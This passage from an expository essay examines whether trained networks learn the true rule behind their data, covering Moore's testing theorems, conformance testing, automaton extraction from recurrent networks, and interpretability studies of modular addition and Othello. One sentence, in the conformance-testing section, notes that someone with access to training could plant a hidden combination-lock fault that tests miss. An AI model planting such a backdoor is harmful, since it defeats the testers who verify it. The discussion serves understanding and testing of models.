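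The evidence for Newton's law in the unchanged network is also modest. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, below the 0.9 that Liu and colleagues consider only a partial representation. The correlation fell to about 0.4 for Venus. Symbolic regression on the probe's outputs gave a formula with a 1/r² term, but that term contains neither mass, and the formula has an extra term that depends on the distance and the star's mass. A simpler candidate from the same search, 1/(1/r + 1.16), describes a force that grows with distance.

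Still, this is much better than the linear probe's result on the raw positions, so the network had made the force easier to read. The result also weakens Liu and colleagues' argument about the map. They measured the embeddings, where the coordinates enter, but Internò and colleagues found that the force became most readable in the tenth block of layers. A network can start with a disordered map and order it in later layers. The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* claims that learning the law is impossible without built-in preferences such as smoothness, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

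Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned something from forecasting when it hasn't. Internò and colleagues trained networks to forecast a simulated supernova, but none did so well. When they used a linear probe to predict the gas's internal energy from the unchanged networks, the errors were around 140%, which correctly indicated that the networks held almost no information about it. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, but the network had learned the new task from the fine-tuning labels, so this result isn't evidence of what it had learned from forecasting.

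In a later study, *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) distinguish between a model having the force available and using it. They trained token-based transformers of nearly the same size on 100,000 two-body systems and gave some of the models extra training tasks. Learning to output the planet's angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, improved free-running forecasts, even though the component that output it was not used to make them. In general, however, a better readout of a physical quantity or a better estimate of the local acceleration did not automatically make long forecasts more reliable.

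In the same work, networks forecast pendulums and springs from images. The researchers used learned equations of motion to generate each step, so the forecasts depended on those equations. Over 400 steps, this reduced the typical error in a simple pendulum's angle from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. The researchers supplied the form of the kinetic energy and trained the equations on true accelerations, so the networks did not discover the mechanics unaided.

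Networks trained on several kinds of physics at once have similar limits. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five network designs on eight kinds of physical system under 25 sets of conditions. Their performance depended heavily on the conditions, and neither larger networks nor more complex training data reliably fixed this.

### Data that would separate the accounts

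Planets that pull on each other are the obvious test, because their orbits are no longer exact ellipses. A Newtonian predictor can add a second force of the same form as the first, while a Keplerian one needs a new kind of correction. But it would be unfair to use this test on a network trained only on Vafa and colleagues' systems. Planets in those systems exert no force on each other, so a network that predicted no interaction would have learned its training data correctly. For a fair test, some of the training systems would have to include interactions, and the test systems would have to use new combinations of masses and distances.

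The effect also has to be large enough to matter. A planet as heavy as Jupiter, half an AU from an Earth-like planet, pulls on it with about 0.4% of the Sun's force. Over one week, this shifts the Earth-like planet's next position by about 1/250 of a bin, too little to have much effect on one-step training. The experiment would need heavier planets, finer coordinates or scoring over long free-running forecasts.

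A collision that changes a planet's velocity halfway through the sequence would test whether a network fits one ellipse to its whole context. A Newtonian predictor that already has the star's mass would need only two positions after the collision to predict the new orbit. A predictor that fits a single ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one until the old positions dropped out of its context. Accurate predictions soon after the collision would be less conclusive than errors, since a Keplerian predictor could also detect the change and fit a new ellipse to the recent positions.

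Another useful test would change the force law slightly, so that the pull falls off a little faster than the inverse square of the distance and the orbits become ellipses that slowly turn. Researchers could fine-tune both of Liu and colleagues' networks on a few such orbits and compare how quickly their forecasts improve at distances absent from those orbits. A network that computes forces would have to adjust one relation between distance and pull, while a network that fits fixed ellipses would need a different kind of curve. Both networks would still output positions, whereas in the original experiment they had to learn a new task from force labels.

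## What tests on inputs and outputs can prove

Tests with interacting planets or an altered force law would compare a predictor's outputs with the truth without looking inside the predictor. Such tests can always expose an error. In 1956, Edward Moore studied whether a finite number of them could also establish an extensional match for state machines. The light switch can serve as an example. Its input is 1 for a press and 0 for no press, and after each input it outputs whether the light is on. A reset turns the light off.

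### Moore's two results

Moore's first result limits how long a test has to be. If any input makes two states of an n-state machine give different outputs, some input of at most n − 1 symbols does too. We can prove this by grouping states that give the same outputs on every one-symbol input, then regrouping them using two-symbol inputs, three-symbol inputs and so on. Once adding a symbol splits no group, longer inputs won't split any either. There are at least two groups after the first symbol and never more than n, so the splitting ends by length n − 1.

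The same argument applies when we compare a predictor with a rule, because we can treat a rule with n states and a predictor with m states as two parts of one machine with n + m states. If they disagree on any input, they disagree on some input of at most n + m − 1 symbols. For the light switch and a predictor with at most two states, that limit is three symbols, so testing the eight three-symbol inputs is enough to show whether they agree on every input.

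This only works if the tester knows a limit on m. Moore's second result is that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results but would respond differently to a further input. *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that the recorded transitions could be the complete table of a small machine or part of the table of a larger one. Observations can therefore prove a minimum number of states but never a maximum. For example, if a box responds differently to the same symbol after two different histories, it must have at least two states, but no observation can rule out a third.

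### A combination lock

A faulty predictor of the light switch could report correctly except that its 40th report after a reset is wrong if the first 40 symbols match a secret combination. It would need 40 states to track how much of the combination has been matched, and two more for "on" and "off" after a symbol fails to match. So a predictor with 42 states can have a fault that appears for only one of the 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible 40-symbol openings.

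A billion random tests have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of finding the combination. They still establish something. If a predictor fails on a share ε of inputs, the chance that it passes N independent random tests is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

which is below 5% once ε exceeds about 3/N. After a billion tests without an error, a tester can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3 in a billion. This is true of the lock, whose error rate is far lower. But the claim covers only inputs drawn in the same way as the tests. Someone who knows the combination can make the predictor fail every time.

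### Conformance testing

Engineers who check circuits and communication protocols face the same problem when they compare a finished device with its specification. Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, point out that without any assumption about the device the problem is impossible, for Moore's reason. The usual assumption is a limit on its number of states. In the 1970s, M. P. Vasilevskii and Tsun Chow independently showed how to turn that assumption into a proof, provided that the tester can reliably reset the device. With no extra states allowed, the method works as follows:

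1. For each state of the rule, choose an input that leads there from a reset.
2. Choose a set of inputs whose outputs distinguish every pair of states.
3. For each state and each possible next symbol, reset the device, take it to that state, apply the symbol and then apply a distinguishing input. Repeat this for every distinguishing input.

For the light switch, a single 0 distinguishes the two states, because the report is "off" in one and "on" in the other. The method needs only three tests, 00, 100 and 110. A box that passes them responds differently to a 0 after a reset and after one press, so it has two states, and by assumption it has no others. A 0 after any symbol identifies the state that symbol led to. After two presses, for example, the report is "off", so the second press returned the box to its first state. The tests check all four transitions in this way, so a box with at most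 two states that passes them matches the switch on inputs of every length.

Tests remain manageable for larger machines. For a machine with n states and p input symbols, Lee and Yannakakis give a test whose total length grows in proportion to pn³, and for some machines no shorter test is enough.

The number of tests rises steeply if the box may have more states than the rule. To allow for k extra states, the tester has to insert every possible sequence of k further symbols before the distinguishing input. For the light switch, this takes 3 × 2ᵏ tests.

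| Extra states allowed | 0 | 2 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests needed | 3 | 12 | 3,072 | 3.1 million | 3.3 trillion |

No testing method can avoid this growth. Each of the 2⁴⁰ combinations gives a different faulty box with 42 states, 40 more than the switch has, so tests that detect every such box must include every combination.

Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, note that adding one yes-or-no variable to a program can double its number of states, but that in practice testers can run the complete set only for about two or three extra states. Testers also choose the limit on extra states partly by guesswork. Dorofeeva, El-Fakih and Yevtushenko, in *An Improved Conformance Testing Method*, describe the choice as an intuitive process that draws on what the tester knows about the specification and the kind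 of device.

Vaandrager and Melse propose limiting the depth of the extra states instead of their number. They assume that every state of the box lies within k symbols of a state that one of the chosen inputs reaches, and prove that several established methods, including Vasilevskii and Chow's, already cover all such boxes. Three other well-known methods do not always do so. With k = 10, the 3,072 tests for the light switch therefore cover some boxes with as many as 3,071 states, not just those with 12. The tests do not cover the combination lock, which has far fewer states, because some of its states lie nearly 40 symbols deep.

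An assumption about depth is more useful for a neural network, because counting the network's possible states gives a limit too high to be useful. A recurrent network with 100 internal values of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 964 digits. Ordinary training wouldn't reward a network for containing a hidden 40-symbol lock, so a tester might reasonably assume that it has none. That assumption would be much less safe if someone with access to the training wanted to plant one.

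### Reconstructing the rule from questions

A conformance test needs a rule to compare the box with. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) works out a rule from the box itself. It handles automata that accept or reject sequences, and it needs a teacher who can answer whether the box accepts a particular sequence (a *membership query*) and whether a proposed automaton matches the box on every sequence (an *equivalence query*). If the automaton doesn't match, the teacher has to supply a sequence on which it and the box differ.

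Suppose the box accepts a sequence if it leaves the light on. The box rejects the empty sequence and accepts 1, so the learner records two states. It then tries each symbol from each state. The box rejects 0 and 11, as it did the empty sequence, and accepts 10, as it did 1. The learner has found no further states, so it proposes a two-state automaton. If the box is a real light switch, the teacher agrees and the learner is finished.

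The learner would make the same proposal for a combination lock. It would discover that something was missing only from the teacher's answer to the equivalence query, a sequence that begins with the secret combination. With a perfect teacher, L* is efficient. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives a complexity proportional to mn², where n is the number of states and m is the length of the longest counterexample, and the learner makes at most n proposals.

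Running the box is enough to answer a membership query but not an equivalence query. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) notes that conformance testing gives a guaranteed answer when the size of the system is known, which it usually isn't. So L* doesn't get around Moore's second result, because all the difficulty is now in answering the equivalence query.

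Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, applied L* to trained recurrent networks. To answer equivalence queries, they divided the network's internal states into a few regions, which gave them a rough automaton to compare with the learner's proposal. They then looked for a sequence on which the two disagreed and ran the network on it. If the proposal was wrong, the sequence was a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions and started again. This search uses the network's activations, so it isn't fully black-box, but every counterexample is an ordinary input that anyone can check.

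The method found errors in networks that had seemed perfect. One network learned to recognise simple email addresses, with a name, an @ sign, a domain and an ending such as ".com". It classified all 40,000 training examples and all 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, the search found that it also accepted "25.net", "2hs.net" and "5x.nem", none of which contains an @ sign. Random sampling found no such error in 400 seconds.

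By the 3/N rule, 2,000 correct answers with no errors support an error rate below 0.15% on examples like those in the test. Weiss and colleagues made the invalid addresses in both the training and test sets by altering up to nine characters of valid ones. Very short strings without an @ sign were probably rare in both sets, which would explain how the network could score 100% without learning that the sign is required.

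Two other networks classified strings of letters and brackets by whether the brackets were balanced. For each network, successive proposals from L* handled deeper nesting, and every counterexample added one level. The search reached eight levels for both networks, while random sampling reached only two for one and three for the other. The search also found an unbalanced string that one network accepted, although that network had made no mistakes on its more than 44,000 training examples.

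The method also gives evidence that networks can learn the rule. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata, and for 36 of them the extraction ended with exactly the automaton that the network was supposed to learn. They note that the extracted automaton isn't guaranteed to match the network, because the rough automaton and the proposal can agree and both be wrong. In one experiment, the extraction stopped at a two-state automaton that described the network poorly.

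A transformer has no single internal state of fixed size that could be divided in the same way. But searching for errors doesn't require one, since Balogh and Jelasity's opponent found a fault in every chess network from the network's outputs.

### Learning without knowing when to stop

E. Mark Gold's 1967 concept of *identification in the limit* describes what a learner can still achieve when no finite test is conclusive. The learner keeps receiving data from a source and proposing rules. It succeeds if it makes only finitely many wrong proposals and then settles permanently on a correct rule. It doesn't have to detect when it has reached that rule.

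Suppose a box may be a light switch or a lock with a combination of any length, and every input eventually comes up. A learner can propose the switch until an output contradicts it, then propose the lock with the combination just entered. In either case, the learner is wrong for only a finite time. But if the box is a switch, the learner can never rule out a lock with a longer combination than any tried so far.

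Gold also showed that what can be learned depends on whether the data include invalid strings. Suppose a learner sees only valid strings, all made of the letter "a", and must work out whether they have a maximum length. If it settles on "no maximum" after seeing strings of up to 50 letters, the true limit could be 50, and no later example would correct it. If it always proposes the longest length so far, it never settles when there is no limit. So no learner can succeed in every case. If the data also included invalid strings, the learner could assume there is no maximum until it saw a string that was too long.

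Next-value prediction fits into the same framework. A predictor sees the start of an infinite sequence of whole numbers and forecasts the next number. The sequence comes from a given class, and each sequence in the class can be generated by some program. The predictor succeeds on a sequence if only finitely many of its forecasts are wrong. In the strict version used here, the predictor is a program that must give a forecast for every finite list of numbers, even one that begins no sequence in the class.

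A predictor that succeeds in this sense can be turned into a learner that finds a correct program. After each error, the learner proposes a program that stores the sequence up to and including the number the predictor missed, then continues it by feeding the predictor its own outputs. After the predictor's last error, its forecasts match the true sequence, so feeding it its own outputs gives the same numbers as feeding it the true ones. The program is then an extensional match, but it contains the predictor, so its procedure may have nothing in common with the source's.

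The reverse doesn't hold, because for some classes of sequences it is easy to find a correct program but impossible to predict the next term reliably. One example, given a numbering of all programs, is the class of sequences whose first term is the number of a program that generates the whole sequence. A learner can find a correct program by reading the first term. But for any predictor that always answers, the class contains a sequence that starts with the number of a program generating it and makes each later term one more than the predictor's forecast, so every forecast after the first term is wrong. Such a sequence exists because a standard theorem in computability guarantees that a program can refer to its own number.

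This result depends on the strict version. If the predictor has to answer only on beginnings of sequences in the class, it can read the first term, run the program it encodes, and forecast perfectly. Given some other list of numbers, the predictor might run a program that never stops, which the strict version forbids.

When the candidate rules form a finite list, even the number of errors can be limited. At each step, the predictor forecasts the value that the largest number of remaining rules predict, then discards every rule that was wrong. Each wrong forecast eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so with N candidates the predictor makes at most log₂ N errors, or 19 for a million candidates. These errors can occur at any time, so a long run of correct forecasts doesn't show that the last error has passed.

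### Short rules with unpredictable outputs

The voting method also doesn't account for the amount of computation needed, which can make prediction infeasible even when the rule is short and everyone knows it. A *pseudorandom generator* expands a short secret number, the seed, into a long sequence of bits that looks random. A design by Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub squares the current number, divides by a fixed number N, keeps the remainder as the next number, and outputs the remainder's last binary digit. With N = 77 and a seed of 4, the numbers are 16, 25, 9, 4 and then 16 again, and the bits are 0, 1, 1, 0 and then 0 again.

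This small example repeats after four steps. In practice, N is the product of two secret primes with hundreds of digits each. Anyone who could feasibly predict the next bit noticeably more than half the time could also find those primes. Nobody knows how to do that efficiently. With a 1,000-bit seed, voting would make at most 1,000 errors, but it would require a separate calculation for each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible seeds.

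Cryptographers call this requirement the *next-bit test*. A generator passes if no feasible program that has seen the earlier bits can predict the next one noticeably better than chance. Andrew Yao proved in 1982 that any generator passing the next-bit test also passes every other feasible test of randomness. Suppose some test outputs "random" at rates that differ by ε between ℓ generated bits and ℓ coin flips. Replacing the generated bits with coin flips one at a time changes that rate by ε in total, so at least one replacement must change it by at least ε/ℓ, and the test could help to guess that bit.

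A person who knows this generator's rule but not its current number will therefore score about 50%, the same as someone who knows nothing. Predictions of a chaotic source can also fail despite the right rule, but the first few steps are easy to predict, while this person can't predict even the generator's next bit. A tester could tell the two people apart by revealing the current number, since only the person who knows the rule could then work out the following bits.

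### Longer inputs, altered conventions and rare cases

Researchers who want stronger evidence than an ordinary test score usually test the model on inputs that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Each test excludes particular wrong rules, and its value depends on how plausible those rules were.

Tests on longer inputs can rule out methods that work only up to a certain length. Adding two numbers from right to left takes a machine with only two states, "carry" and "no carry". By Moore's first result, if a predictor with m states works through the columns in the same way and ever makes a mistake, it must make one on some sum of at most m + 1 columns. So a predictor that got every sum of up to ten digits right but failed on an eleven-digit one would need at least ten states instead of two. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that leading models lose accuracy on longer numbers, which suggests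 that they weren't simply running the two-state procedure. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that runs the correct procedure with occasional slips would also make more errors on longer numbers.

Some of Weiss and colleagues' networks did much better on longer words. The researchers had selected networks using words of at most 28 symbols. In nine experiments with ten-state rules, the extracted automata still agreed with the networks on about 99.9% of random words of 1,000 symbols, and eight of these automata had only ten or eleven states. These networks were apparently still following nearly the same small automaton at 35 times the length.

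Changing a convention, such as the number base, tests whether a predictor can apply the same procedure with a different setting. In base nine, for example, 27 + 15 is 43, because 7 and 5 make one nine and three units. A predictor that adds in decimal will answer 42. The sum 23 + 14 doesn't test this, because it is 37 in both bases. Success on many sums whose answers differ between the two bases is good evidence that the predictor isn't recalling decimal answers. Failure is harder to interpret, because someone can know decimal addition without knowing how to adapt it.

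If an exception to the rule applies to one input in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 random inputs for a 95% chance of including it at least once. A tester who knows the exception can include it deliberately and score it separately, as Gray did with the hidden patterns of a cellular automaton. A directed search like Weiss and colleagues' can also find errors that nobody thought to test for, such as the missing @ sign.

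A predictor that passes all of these tests could still contain a combination lock. The tester can rule this out only with a limit on the number or depth of the predictor's states. For a trained network, evidence for such a limit has to come from the network's design, training or activations.

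## Evidence from inside the model

Moore's results apply to a machine whose internals cannot be inspected, but someone who has a trained network's parameters can record and change its internal activations. A *probe* reads a quantity, such as a board position, from the activations. An *intervention* tests a hypothesis about the network by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as expected. *Reverse engineering* is the attempt to work out the network's whole procedure.

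### What each method adds to a score

A high prediction score doesn't show whether the predictor keeps track of the source's state. If a probe can read the state from the network's activations, it is more likely that the predictor tracks it, but the probe may be computing part of the state itself. Suppose a network stores two bits and never compares them. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, can't tell whether the bits are equal. A probe with a small hidden layer can, because it makes the comparison itself, so its success would show only that the network had kept both bits. The example also shows that a linear probe can fail even when the activations contain all the information.

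A probe can't show that the network uses the information it stores. To test that, researchers can edit the activations until a probe reads a different position, then check whether the network's next moves fit the new position. The new outputs must match the hypothesis's predictions, since a large enough edit will disrupt almost any network, and arbitrary edits shouldn't produce the same outputs. Beckmann and colleagues' edits to the taxi network met both conditions.

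Reverse engineering gives evidence about the procedure as well as the state. It can mislead when researchers look for a familiar algorithm, describe the part of the network that fits it and overlook the rest. A good safeguard is to replace parts of the network with the formula they propose and check whether the network's answers stay the same.

### Modular addition

The best-understood case is addition on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They used 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums for training. The network soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers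 call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

The test covered every sum left out of training, so the final score is nearly enough by itself to establish that the network's outputs match the rule's. It can't show how the network adds.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on several circles, much like the circles in Llama 3.1 8B. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle w_k·a, where w_k = 2πk/113. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and full turns drop out, which takes care of the remainder. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine. If α is the angle of a and β the angle of b, it combines them using the identities

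$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta$$

It then gives each possible answer c a score that is roughly a weighted sum of

$$\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

over its circles. This cosine is 1 on every circle when c is the correct answer.

For example, 100 + 50 is 150, which becomes 37 after subtracting 113. On the circle with k = 14, the number 100 is at 140.2° and 50 is at 70.1°. Their cosines are −0.768 and 0.341, and their sines are 0.640 and 0.940. The first identity gives the cosine of the combined angle as −0.262 − 0.602 = −0.864, and the second gives its sine as 0.218 − 0.722 = −0.504. That angle is 210.3°, which is the position of 37 on the circle.

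One circle isn't enough, because 45 is only 3.2° from 37 on this one. The network mainly uses five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows what each circle adds to the score of four possible answers if all five have equal weight.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
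| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 53 and 21, which tie because both are 16 away from 37. Some wrong answers score well on each circle, but none scores well on all five.

Several checks support this account. The cosine formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's 113³ (about 1.4 million) scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the scores with the formula, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸, so what the formula leaves out seems to be mostly noise. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the loss, but removing any other frequency did not increase it. When they removed the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the final layer receives the result, the loss rose to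 5.27, worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability.

### Watching the procedure form

Once the researchers knew the final procedure, they could measure how much of it was present earlier in training. *Restricted loss* is the network's loss when they keep only the five key frequencies in its output. *Excluded loss* is its loss on the training sums when they remove only those frequencies. A network that relies on memorised sums should have a low excluded loss, because memorised answers don't depend on a few particular frequencies.

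| Passes through the data | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | high | starts to fall | rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle period, training and test loss both stay flat while the network gradually shifts from memorisation to the circle procedure. Test loss drops only in the last period, when the network removes the memorised answers. *Weight decay*, a penalty on large parameters, drives this removal because the circle procedure needs smaller parameters than memorisation does. In these experiments, networks generalised only if they were trained with weight decay or a similar penalty, and with enough training data they did so without the delay.

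*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a similar explanation by Varma and colleagues, in which a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that is more efficient under weight decay. This explanation correctly predicted two new effects. In "ungrokking", a network that has generalised stops generalising when it trains further on too few examples. In "semi-grokking", a network generalises late and only partially.

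These measures don't yet give advance warning. The same review notes that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages. Nanda and colleagues say they can't predict when the jump will happen, and that their analysis took a lot of manual work on one small task.

The circles also appear in other networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the same trigonometric mechanism in a diffusion model that works with images of numbers. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) cites similar features in large language models doing arithmetic. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) finds that the random starting values of a two-layer network's parameters determine which frequencies it ends up with.

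### The Clock and the Pizza

Even on modular addition, networks can arrive at different procedures. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two designs to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer used the procedure above, which they call the Clock. In the other design, they fixed the attention so that the network couldn't use it to multiply. This network also placed the numbers on circles, but it worked with the midpoint between the two points, a procedure they call the Pizza. On a single circle with frequency w, the two procedures give the answer c these scores:

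$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre of the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 lie opposite each other, and so do 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza can't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but the Pizza gives low scores to pairs that come close. The network compensates by using several circles, since two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle may be close together on another.

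When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the second network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. With only its three main circles, the second network got 91.4% of sums right, while the standard network got 100%.

Output scores help show whether a network uses the Pizza or the Clock procedure, which can't be determined from correct answers alone or from a probe that finds numbers arranged on circles, since both networks have those circles. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the two numbers, on a scale from 0 to 1 where higher values mean less dependence. The value was 0.17 for the Pizza network and 0.85 for the Clock network. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied this measure to networks trained with several different learning rules and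 found values from 0.976 to 0.990, so none of them appeared to be a Pizza network.

McCracken and colleagues replied in 2025 that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm, which narrows down the answer by combining approximate information from several frequencies. The disagreement is partly about how much detail to use in describing a procedure, as it was with neurons and circles in Llama. The two procedures still differ in which sums are difficult for them.

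### Reading and editing an Othello board

Othello is a better test than modular addition of whether a network tracks a changing state, because modular addition requires no memory of earlier steps. Two players place discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour.

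In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained eight-layer transformers to predict the next move in Othello from the list of squares played so far. The networks were never given the rules or shown the board. One was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 championship games. The table gives the percentage of positions in which each network's first choice was illegal, and the percentage of squares that probes misclassified at the best layer.

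| Training | Illegal moves | Linear probe errors | Nonlinear probe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.29 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 5.17 | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random games | 0.01 | 20.4 | 1.7 |

To rule out recall of whole games, they also trained a network on games that used only three of the four possible opening moves. It chose illegal moves just 0.02% of the time.

The researchers then edited the activations of the random-game network until the nonlinear probe read one disc differently, and compared the network's moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of moves that the network missed or wrongly included from 2.68 to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board state encoded in its activations, because it can't have stored the correct moves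 for positions that never occur.

But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the nonlinear probe, rather than the network, might have computed the board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely resolved this doubt by probing for whether each disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A linear probe then read 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 75.0% when it had to read colours. A disc is black if it is "mine" on Black's turn or "yours" on White's, so working out its colour requires comparing two bits, which a linear probe can't do.

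This also made the edits simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added one fixed list of numbers to the activations in each layer, which reduced the average number of wrong moves from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc the same way reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. Edits to a single layer work less well. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that several layers build the board gradually while others are already using it, so controlling it may require edits to more than one layer.

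### How the network works out the board

A person follows an Othello game by updating the board after every move. A game can last 60 moves, and an eight-layer network can't make 60 updates one after another. It also can't start each update from the finished board from the previous move, because it completes that board only in its later layers. It must use some kind of shortcut, as the transformers that track state machines do.

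In 2024, researchers examined the inside of the random-game network and found many narrow rules. For example, when a player has just placed a disc on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The neuron doesn't apply the same rule anywhere else on the board. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result.

The network also seems to use local rules to choose legal moves. The researchers counted 1,036 arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. For about 75% of them, at least one neuron across three of the middle and later layers recognised the arrangement almost perfectly. Switching off such a neuron typically lowered the probability of the move by only a percentage point or two, so no single neuron determines the choice. The researchers' best guess was that the network works entirely by such rules, but they couldn't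 exclude the possibility that it also uses a compact algorithm.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, so not every prediction depends on the full board. Simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. The board still affects predictions late in the game, since editing it then reduced the average number of wrong moves from 1.988 to 0.112.

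### Championship games and legal-move groups

Tests by Vafa and colleagues in 2024 found a sharp difference between the two original networks. The random-game network did well on compression and distinction, while the championship network usually treated two openings differently even when they led to the same board. When the researchers forced the networks to continue from moves they hadn't chosen, the championship network failed immediately and the random-game network produced nearly perfect games. Vafa and colleagues say the older tests made the two networks look similar, but the gap was already large in Li and colleagues' figures. If errors are independent, the championship network's illegal-move rate of 5.17% would leave only about 4% of 60-move games entirely legal, compared with more than 99% at the random-game network's rate of 0.01%.

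The championship network trained on less than a hundredth as much data as the random-game network, and its games showed only moves that good players chose. It also learned to use more of the board. Li and colleagues edited squares one at a time to see which affected a predicted move. The random-game network relied almost entirely on the discs that made the move legal, while the championship network also relied on many others, as a player with a strategy would.

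In 2025, Vafa and colleagues applied their inductive bias probe to five kinds of network trained to predict Othello moves. The transformer scored 0.70 for consistency on the same board and 0.62 for distinguishing different boards. An untrained transformer scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves had not improved either score. All the networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allow the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often produced a wrong board that still implied the right moves.

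This result is compatible with the earlier evidence that a network uses the board, because the experiments measure different things. Li's and Nanda's groups edited a network's activations without retraining it and found that its moves depend on the board it represents. The inductive bias probe tests which features a network relies on when it learns a new task from a few examples. In random games every legal move is equally likely, so a network only needs to output the set of legal moves. Its last layers have to represent that set, which probably makes it the easiest feature for fine-tuning to use, even if earlier layers represent the full board.

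The probe's random labels are also harder to learn in Othello than on the line with five positions. A hundred labels cover every position on the line, but most Othello test boards don't appear in the fine-tuning data, so the probe can only measure which boards the network treats alike. A network that stores the exact board along with traces of the game's history might give different answers for the same board. The networks may also have been weaker than the original, since Vafa and colleagues report a legal-move rate of about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another.

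The local rules don't conflict with the edits either, because they concern how the network computes the board and the edits concern how it uses the result. The evidence suggests that the random-game network has an internal state that closely matches the real board but computes it differently from a person. It doesn't support the idea that the network will use that board for any new task. Poor transfer has practical consequences, because Vafa and colleagues found that networks with better probe scores also learned new tasks about the board more easily, such as judging which colour has more discs.

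### Distinctions that matter later

Training that rewards only next-token prediction gives a network no obvious reason to distinguish two boards with the same legal moves. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this question in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, using token sequences generated by *hidden Markov models*, which move at random between hidden states and output a token at each step. An observer who knows the rule but sees only the tokens can calculate the probability of each hidden state. For a hidden Markov model, the belief state is this list of probabilities.

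One of their sources outputs two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ. Suppose the observer knows where each group of three starts. After a first bit of 0 or 1, the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the best next-token forecast is the same. But the two cases allow different continuations:

| First bit | Possible next two bits |
|---|---|
| 0 | 00 or 11 |
| 1 | 01 or 10 |

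The observer has to remember the first bit to predict the third. A transformer trained only to predict the next token could ignore the first bit for one step and look it up later.

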